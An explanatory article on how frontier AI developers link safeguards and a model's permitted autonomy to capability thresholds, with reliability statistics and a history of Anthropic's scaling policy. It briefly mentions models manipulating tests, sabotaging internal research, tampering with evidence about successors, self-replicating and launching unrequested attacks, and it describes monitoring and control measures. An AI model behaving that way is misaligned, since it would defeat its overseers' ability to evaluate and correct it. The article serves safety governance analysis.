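# How frontier AI developers tie a model's permitted autonomy to its measured capability

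## What capability thresholds are and what they control

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI developer commits to applying stronger safeguards to a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time), each publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities require which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm, such as filters on what users can get from the model, monitoring, restrictions on who may use it, and security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief needs to run a copy).

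The frameworks cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other policies cover smaller harms, such as a model deleting a customer's files by mistake.

### The if-then form

Each framework rests on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before the developer does Z. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped to develop the idea, works through an example in which X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store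 it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. Z covers storing the model as well as deploying it, so a developer that cannot put Y in place should not keep such a model at all.

Commitments tied to a capability threshold are appealing partly because people who disagree about the future can agree to them. Someone who expects a model to reach the threshold next year and someone who thinks no model ever will can both sign, because the commitment requires little beyond testing until a model comes close.

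It is hard to know whether a model has reached X. The decisive experiment would be to give amateurs the model and some basic equipment and see whether they build the weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers use easier tests instead, and the Carnegie primer recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the model is near X. In practice, the safeguards often become required when the developer can no longer rule X out.

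OpenAI applied its own version of the rule in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it therefore required stronger safeguards.

### The three frameworks and their imitators

Anthropic published the first of the three in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists for each threshold what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

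OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches a High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation measures.

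Other companies have since written similar policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, compared the twelve policies that existed that December. Nine set capability thresholds (all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, and eleven describe security for the model's weights. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability in testing, and a developer that tests weakly can stay under almost any threshold. The figures for halting predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

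As METR notes, California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, and signatories to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act are expected to define risk tiers by capability. OpenAI addresses these requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

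### Competence and latitude

People can decide whether to let a person or a system act unsupervised based on its demonstrated ability or its past behavior. For a new employee, both usually support the same decision. An employee who does small jobs well gets larger ones, then wider access, then the authority to approve work alone, and the manager rarely needs to ask whether the employee earned each step through skill or conduct.

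When a model demonstrates a capability, the first result is more restrictions. OpenAI places its High threshold for AI self-improvement at the point where a model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". A person who reached that level could expect fewer checks on their work, but when a model reaches it, OpenAI must have a higher standard of security controls in place. Models that lack a capability are allowed more latitude. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks.

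A system's clean record in real use counts for much less than its measured capability. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

The contrast with the employee is only partial. A developer can restore a model's latitude once it judges the safeguards sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to make that judgment, and the company's leadership decides. Employers also watch people more closely as they become able to do more damage. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. At that point, Anthropic recommends tighter limits on humans as well, with controls strong enough that even the chief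 executive could not easily bypass the rules on internal use.

### Capability, propensity and access

Three things determine how dangerous a model is: what it is able to do (capability), what it tends to do (propensity), and what tools, networks, credentials and data it can reach (access).

A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software has nothing of value to attack when it runs on a machine sealed off from every network. If it has a live internet connection and strongly tends to stay within its task, it will probably do no harm, but the developer now depends on that tendency. If it has the connection and tends to take shortcuts, it could cause a serious incident even without a malicious user. A malicious user would supply the intent, so the propensity that matters would be the model's readiness to comply.

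Developers make the same division in their own documents, though not always in these words. OpenAI lists several claims that could show that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) is safe. The model may be unable to carry out tasks autonomously (capability), it may consistently follow human values and instructions (propensity), or restricted permissions may leave it no way to act (access). OpenAI also accepts effective oversight as a reason to consider the model safe, since people or other AI systems may catch a harmful action in time.

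One of Anthropic's thresholds combines capability and access, whereas most of the others in the three frameworks depend on capability alone. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic lists it under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and a developer could cross it through usage alone, by giving an existing model more to do without any new training. The threshold does not include propensity, but evidence that the models do not tend to deceive or sabotage users may form part of the safety argument that Anthropic thinks a developer should make once the threshold is crossed. Propensity is harder to establish by testing than capability or access, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

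### How a threshold reaches a model's autonomy

The frameworks seldom state how much a model may do without a person approving each step. They mostly treat autonomy as an ability for the developer to measure. For instance, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes the ability to find and exploit flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention". But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "Long-range Autonomy" only among the areas that need more study, without a threshold of its own. The frameworks govern permitted autonomy indirectly, by setting conditions on what the developer may do with the model at each stage of its life cycle.

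Training is the earliest of these stages. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown in practice. When it was published that August, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Work involving Astra had to move into more strictly isolated environments, and much of it stopped until it could be moved. This was not purely an application of the if-then rule, because OpenAI was responding to actual conduct as well as measured capability, following a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

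Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, comes next, often well before public release. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, this can include high-value work such as automating AI research. A rule that applied only to public release would not cover such use, so OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level, before external launches of models that reach its thresholds. For advanced capabilities in machine learning research, Flynn and colleagues extend the review to large internal deployments.

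Some limits on internal use apply regardless of a model's test results. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Conditions on tool use come closest to a direct rule about autonomy. From August 2026, OpenAI required automated monitoring of every training run of this kind, and every evaluation, in which a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol used tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. When the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its staff and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The model may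 therefore act without approval for each step, provided that it is monitored and staff can stop it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

A Critical rating can limit a model's release to a few customers without preventing it altogether. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI released it in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to more approved security professionals later.

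### Drawing out what a model can do

All of these conditions depend on the developer knowing what the model can do, and a model's first answer to a test question is a poor guide. According to the Carnegie primer, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when prompted differently, trained further or given tools. The effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation.

OpenAI tries to draw out as much of a model's capability as a capable adversary could. Its testers use the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and keep notes). If OpenAI intends to release the weights, the testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because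 techniques for drawing out capability keep improving afterward.

Developers do not always reach this standard. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated the model's capability was low. Evaluations can also overestimate capability, according to the Carnegie primer, when a model passes a test because it memorised similar tasks in training.

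Careful people with good access to the evidence can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Developers and reviewers can draw on capability tests, the judgement of staff who work with the models, measures of how fast AI research is moving, and the models' operating records and incidents.

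## Why a good record does not carry over to a new model

Suppose a model has carried out 3,000 tasks without a person approving each step, and has caused no harm. Its developer then trains a more capable model and must decide how freely the new model may act. The safety frameworks give the earlier model's record little weight, though an employer would rely heavily on such a record. The first reason is the statistics of rare failures.

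### How much 3,000 clean runs show

If a model fails independently on each run with the same unknown probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean streak very unlikely, so the streak is evidence against high rates. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the streak would have had a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%.

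A record of 3,000 runs without a failure does not show that a model never fails. A model that fails on average once in 2,000 runs would still have more than a one-in-five chance of producing that record.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure in a table for engineers, who would need 4,600 clean runs for 99% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood had heard of many developers who simply put their hours of trouble-free operation into the formula and declared the software good enough. The formula works only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, the chance of failure stays constant, each run starts from a known state, and somebody has noticed and recorded every failure.

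Even a rare difference between new inputs and those in the operating record can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that one particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating record doesn't contain that combination, because nobody does maintenance during normal use. If a new customer's inputs occasionally include it, the software will occasionally stop doing its job, even though every other input matches the record.

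Language models fit all of these conditions poorly. Some users deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A model that works as an agent may carry notes and files from one task into the next. If it leaves a subtle flaw in a program and nobody finds it for months, the run is recorded as clean in the meantime.

Statisticians can relax some of the assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious bounds for an assessor who doubts that the runs are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case chance of future failure-free operation across a range of starting assumptions. These methods make the arithmetic safer to use, but an assessor still cannot count one model's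 runs as runs of another.

### Counting the old runs toward the new model

The new model is a different system, so technically its count of clean runs starts at zero. That seems too strict, because the same company trained both models, probably by similar methods, and will use them for many of the same tasks. One simple compromise is to count each old run as a fraction of a run of the new model.

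| Weight given to each old run | Equivalent runs of the new model | 95% upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1/2 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 1/10 | 300 | 1% |
| 1/100 | 30 | about 10% |
| 0 | 0 | none |

If the old model's record is given a weight of one tenth, the upper bound on the new model's failure rate is ten times higher than it was for the old model. If the weight is zero, there is no bound, because nothing in the data rules out a new model that fails every time.

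In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) accept that experience with earlier products can support confidence in a new one, but only if the products are very similar, and they point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. They ask, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system (one that controls an aircraft electronically). The problem is worse for AI models because a developer trains a new model largely to do things the old one could not, and the old model has no relevant runs on those tasks.

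A developer might instead argue that its methods are reliable because all its earlier models turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this too. For an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a method succeeds, the probability of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models that is 6/7, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the sixth will not be good. Even this assumes that the six projects are as alike as repeated tosses of one coin.

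Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, make a more generous assumption about the successor. Their assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, the new system has a 90% chance of matching the old failure rate and a 10% chance of always failing. Before any testing, the assessor should then expect a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, which is a hundred times the old system's rate.

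Clean runs of the new system quickly reduce this problem. In a variant where the assessor is only 99% sure that the old system's rate is below 0.001, the worst-case expectation starts at about 11%. It falls to 0.5% after ten clean runs of the new system and to just over 0.1% after 1,000, but on these assumptions it can never fall below 0.1%. The old system's record therefore has some value once the new system has a short record of its own.

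A cautious assessor might not rely on that result for frontier models, because the 90% confidence is hard to justify when the UK's AI Security Institute found a newer OpenAI model more prone than its predecessor to launch unrequested attacks in simulation. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the seemingly cautious shortcut of taking the old system's estimated failure rates and updating them with the new system's clean runs, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. The improvement may have turned a system bad enough to fail a short test into a mildly bad one that would pass it.

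### Failures too rare to wait for

A 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate might be good enough for a model that drafts emails, but the frameworks deal with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, for which one failure in 1,000 runs would be far too many. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one catastrophe in a billion runs, a developer would need three billion runs without one.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing could do little to establish that a system met this standard. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a system run for t hours without failing, the observer can give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. Engineers would therefore have to test a system for a billion hours without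 failure before they could expect it to run that long again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Seeing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also considered fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating from the improvement, but this helped little because the last bugs are so rare that finding one would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

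Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run a great many copies of a popular model at once, which makes three billion runs more feasible than 1.14 million years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and similarly conceded that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. As the number of runs grows, however, the main doubt shifts to whether the test setup is realistic and whether the procedure for checking outputs can be trusted.

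Real use avoids the problem of making tests realistic, but it exposes the public to the risk that the runs are supposed to measure. The developer will also probably release another model before it has finished learning about this one.

### The "proven in use" rule

Safety engineers call their formal version of the argument from a good record "proven in use". It appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants. Under this provision, a buyer may sometimes rely on a component's history instead of showing that its maker developed it to the standard.

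The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) lists strict conditions: recorded hours of operation, a formal system for collecting failures that separates dangerous ones from safe ones, evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, and evidence about how the manufacturer manages quality and design changes. For existing software, a specification from IEC (2016) offers the route only for safety functions at levels 1 and 2, the two least demanding of the standard's four levels.

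Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the standard accepts operating experience only from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Experience with a slightly different version does not qualify, so an earlier AI model's record would not count for a newly trained one.

Salako and colleagues think it would be fair to call this rule "too Draconian", because small changes rarely ruin a system. The old evidence is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and the reduction is hard to quantify. They prefer to ask what reason there is to believe that the change made the system no worse. In one of their examples, engineers leave a safety system alone and add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. Barring an unexpected interaction between the two, the combined system fails only on demands where the original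 would also have failed, so the original's record carries over.

If a developer keeps the same model and adds a monitor that can stop it, there is a good argument for continuing to count the model's record, but that argument doesn't apply to a newly trained model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) allow that engineers can build up trust through a series of small improvements, each left in service long enough to acquire its own record, provided they understand how the parts interact. A new frontier model is seldom a small improvement. Training alters the whole network, nobody can isolate the changed part and test it separately, and by METR's measurements the length of task that models can complete has recently doubled every few months.

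### Clean because the model was harmless, or because it was weak

So far the argument has treated the successor as a system that might be worse. There is a further difficulty even if the successor is no more inclined to cause harm than its predecessor. As probabilities, capability, opportunity (which depends on access) and propensity multiply to give the rate of harm:

rate of harm = capability × opportunity × propensity

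A developer who sees a clean record can mistake a model's lack of skill or opportunity for good behavior. For example, a model might be disposed to break into another company's server in 2% of the cases where this offered a shortcut to finishing its task. If it does not know how to break into servers, 3,000 runs will produce no break-ins. If its successor has the same propensity and does know how, the developer should expect about 60 break-ins over 3,000 runs that all offer the shortcut. Similarly, a year of harmless work on a machine without a network connection shows very little about what a model will do once it has a connection.

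Capability, unlike propensity, lets a developer put an upper limit on harm. Propensity cannot exceed 1, so the rate of harm cannot exceed capability multiplied by opportunity. If capability is close to zero, the developer can tolerate knowing nothing about the model's tendencies. For misuse, assuming a propensity of 1 is hardly pessimistic, since a malicious user may find a way around the model's refusals.

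A developer can also test a capability in an isolated environment before anyone depends on the model, whereas an operating record grows only while people are exposed to the model's possible failures. The harms covered by the frameworks are so large that waiting for the first failure would be unacceptable, even if the developer learned a great deal from it.

### When "it can't" stops being an answer

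*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety into four kinds. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that outside measures are strong enough to prevent one (control), or that the model is able to cause one but reliably won't (trustworthiness). For much more powerful systems, the developer could rely on the judgement of credible AI advisors (deference).

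Inability is easier to establish than control or trustworthiness, and OpenAI relied on it in April 2025 when it cited its models' limitations as grounds for confidence. A capability threshold marks roughly the point where a developer can no longer rely on inability and has to argue from control or trustworthiness instead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability and that this argument will eventually fail if capabilities keep advancing. The alternatives are less well developed, and developers will need them when mistakes would do more harm.

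This also helps explain the broad appeal that the Carnegie primer attributes to if-then commitments. As long as a model clearly lacks the dangerous ability, signatories do not have to settle whether it is well disposed, the question they would be least likely to agree on.

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms follow a similar principle, and Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels, a graded set of safeguards, on their biosafety levels. The four biosafety levels range from basic precautions for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill to sealed suits and airlocks for viruses such as Ebola. The precautions depend mainly on what the organism could do if it escaped. A laboratory that has worked with harmless bacteria for ten years without an accident cannot use that record to justify handling Ebola on an open bench.

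Biosafety levels are an imperfect comparison because they themselves rest on a kind of operating history. Biologists know how dangerous Ebola is largely because it has already killed people, while AI developers are trying to assign a level before their models have caused comparable harm. A model can also become more dangerous when someone finds a better way to prompt it, a problem that doesn't arise with viruses.

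### Propensity and access still matter

One objection is that capability is only one of the three factors in the product. A very capable model with excellent tendencies will face the same initial restrictions as one with terrible tendencies. A weaker model with broad access to sensitive systems may face few restrictions, even though it could do considerable damage.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that the frameworks set out what developers must do as capability rises but contain little about who may obtain that capability. It proposes reusing the same thresholds and tests to assign tiers of access. It also cites a proposal for a "safe operating limit" that would cover behavior, society, governance and ethics as well as capability. The argument for this limit is that a capability threshold alone does not stop an AI system from running out of control.

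A threshold determines when a developer must apply safeguards, and the safeguards have to prevent the harm. They can include limits on access, as when OpenAI released its most capable cybersecurity model only to vetted customers. Making the threshold depend on behavior would be riskier, because a developer could then use a clean record to delay the safeguards, and the record might be clean only because earlier models were weak. It seems better to consider evidence about the model's tendencies afterward, as part of the argument that the safeguards are sufficient.

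That reply works less well for weaker models with wide access. Anthropic's "Capability or usage threshold" partly addresses them, because heavy reliance on a model can help trigger the threshold. Most of the other thresholds leave the problem to ordinary security and product rules.

### Why not measure the risk itself?

Capability matters because of the harm it might lead to, so a developer could try to limit the harm directly with a risk threshold, which states how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as a key factor in risk that is easier to evaluate than the risk itself, and suggests using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

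For example, suppose a developer will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model enables a certain kind of attack. It estimates that ten people a year will try, each with a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, so it expects 0.1 people a year to get through. The chance that any one of them succeeds with the model's help must therefore be at most 1 in 1,000. This last figure describes a capability, which testers can at least try to measure.

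The main advantage of the calculation is that it makes the assumptions visible. Without a risk estimate behind it, a capability threshold may be far too strict or far too lax, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. But the result is only as reliable as its inputs. If 100 people try instead of ten, the tolerable success rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and no test of the model can show how many people will try. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that modeling every possible scenario would be extremely difficult, and recommends starting with a limited number. It also recommends making a risk threshold specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Estimates of how many people might attempt a catastrophic attack are unlikely to meet that standard soon, so using capability as a stand-in for risk is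 defensible if developers publish the reasoning that connects the two.

### A capability test is a sample too

The statistics that weaken the argument from a clean record also apply to a model that keeps failing a test. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a dangerous task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 10%, by the same 3/n rule. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has roughly a one-in-five chance of failing all 30 attempts. An attacker who uses that model to try the task 100 times is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once.

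Users will give a model tasks and tools that its testers did not, and further training may change it. A finding that the model cannot do something therefore carries over to a successor no better than a clean safety record does, so developers have to repeat the tests for each substantially more capable model.

Even so, capability tests give better evidence about a new model than operating records do. The testers run the new model itself, so they don't have to guess how much weight to give its predecessor's results. They can also choose tasks of varying difficulty. If the model fails at steps much easier than the dangerous task, the developer has a safety margin that 30 failures at the dangerous task alone would not provide. A single genuine success also shows that the model has the ability, whereas a model could still have a harmful tendency after any number of harmless runs.

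## Anthropic's thresholds and how they changed

A test result can oblige a developer to act only if the developer has already said which results count and what they require. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all of them. The company began with fixed tests and fixed lists of safeguards, and has moved toward written arguments about risk, which its own leadership approves.

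### The 2023 scheme

In the first version, AI Safety Levels (ASLs) classified both models and safeguards. A model at ASL-2 needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that reached ASL-3 needed stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

Autonomous replication and adaptation was one of the abilities that required ASL-3. A model with this ability could keep itself running without human help, for instance by acquiring money and computers, copying itself onto those computers and working around obstacles. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it came to understand the threats better.

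Anthropic also committed to testing its models every three months, and whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, so a model trained with twice the computing power and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The tests were supposed to include a safety buffer, so that a model just below the alarm level would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If its effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, it would still need 1.5 times as much to reach the danger point.

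The buffer works only if testers can predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and they could not. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks without first amending the policy.

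Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair. It concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility. But precise rules, unlike flexible ones, let people tell when a company has broken them.

### Arguments instead of fixed tests

In version 2.0, from October 2024, ASLs now referred only to sets of safeguards, and Anthropic listed the capability thresholds separately. This let Anthropic strengthen its protection against one danger without moving the whole model to a higher class.

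Anthropic changed the replication threshold to a "checkpoint" after concluding that replication ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify ASL-3. A model that reached the checkpoint would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer require those safeguards automatically. In the same version of its policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, because progress might then outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks.

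Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. If a policy requires safeguards for any model that completes ten of 20 named tasks, anyone with access to the results can apply the rule, but if the tasks are badly chosen, the safeguards will arrive too early or too late. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, using whatever evidence it had. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

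This was stricter in one respect, because a developer that must show its model is far below a threshold can't do so with unclear evidence, and so has to apply the safeguards. But the developer also judges whether its own case is good enough, and outsiders no longer have a fixed score to check.

At the same time, Anthropic dropped the six-fold buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. In their place, it promised to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling would affect its results. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones.

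### The revisions of spring 2025

In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program.

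Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It decided that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2, released in May, changed only one footnote, on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

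Anthropic argued that theft by employees adds little to the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. The weapons threat at this level involves many people getting unguarded access to a model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's refusals on almost any request) than through a stolen copy, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated AI research, the main worry was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not require theft.

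### The first trigger

The timing of the footnote attracted attention because Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. This was the first of its models to require a higher set of safeguards. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

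The affirmative-case rule worked as intended here. The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic reported that it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and said the policy had led it to develop better classifiers.

The same finding was much less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to act too. Instead it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

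Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company can handle this doubt by adding safeguards as a precaution, but a rival or legislature that bears the burden of the same safeguards will want stronger evidence than a finding that the risk can't be ruled out.

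### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0, in force from February 2026, was a complete rewrite of the policy. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It now argued that this could leave the world worse off, because if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

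The safeguards for later levels also looked unattainable for a single company. SL5, the top level of a five-level scale for model weight security from RAND, an American research institute, is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic cites RAND's assessment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.

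Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic also stopped using ASLs for future models and now uses the term only for its existing protections. It had found that a fixed list of controls was too rigid for a capability nobody had yet seen. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument must cover. It concedes that, under this approach, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To address this, it would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation.

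### The four thresholds

The table summarises the thresholds as they stand in version 3.4.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Known types of chemical or biological weapon:** AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
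| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** AI replaces scarce world-leading experts | Extend such protections to more uses; share warnings and policy proposals with governments | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** AI that people rely on heavily, with wide access and a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | Report on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
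| **Automated research:** AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger internal attack testing | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The two columns of measures are most similar for the less demanding thresholds. For known weapons and misaligned AI, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but does not guarantee this in either case. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects broadly to lead the industry in reducing risk, but a company could do that and still fall well short of the recommended standard.

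The entry on misaligned AI is why Anthropic's heading, "Capability or usage threshold", includes the word "usage". For now Anthropic thinks this entry is most relevant to models used inside AI companies. Such a model might be able to influence how its successors are trained, and might tamper with the evidence used to judge whether they are safe. While the risk is merely plausible, a developer can argue mainly that the model is unable to cause the harm. Once the risk is more than that, the developer would also need code review, monitoring, restrictions on the model, and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

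Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as evidence that its new models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also cites the new models' training processes and the results of an alignment assessment.

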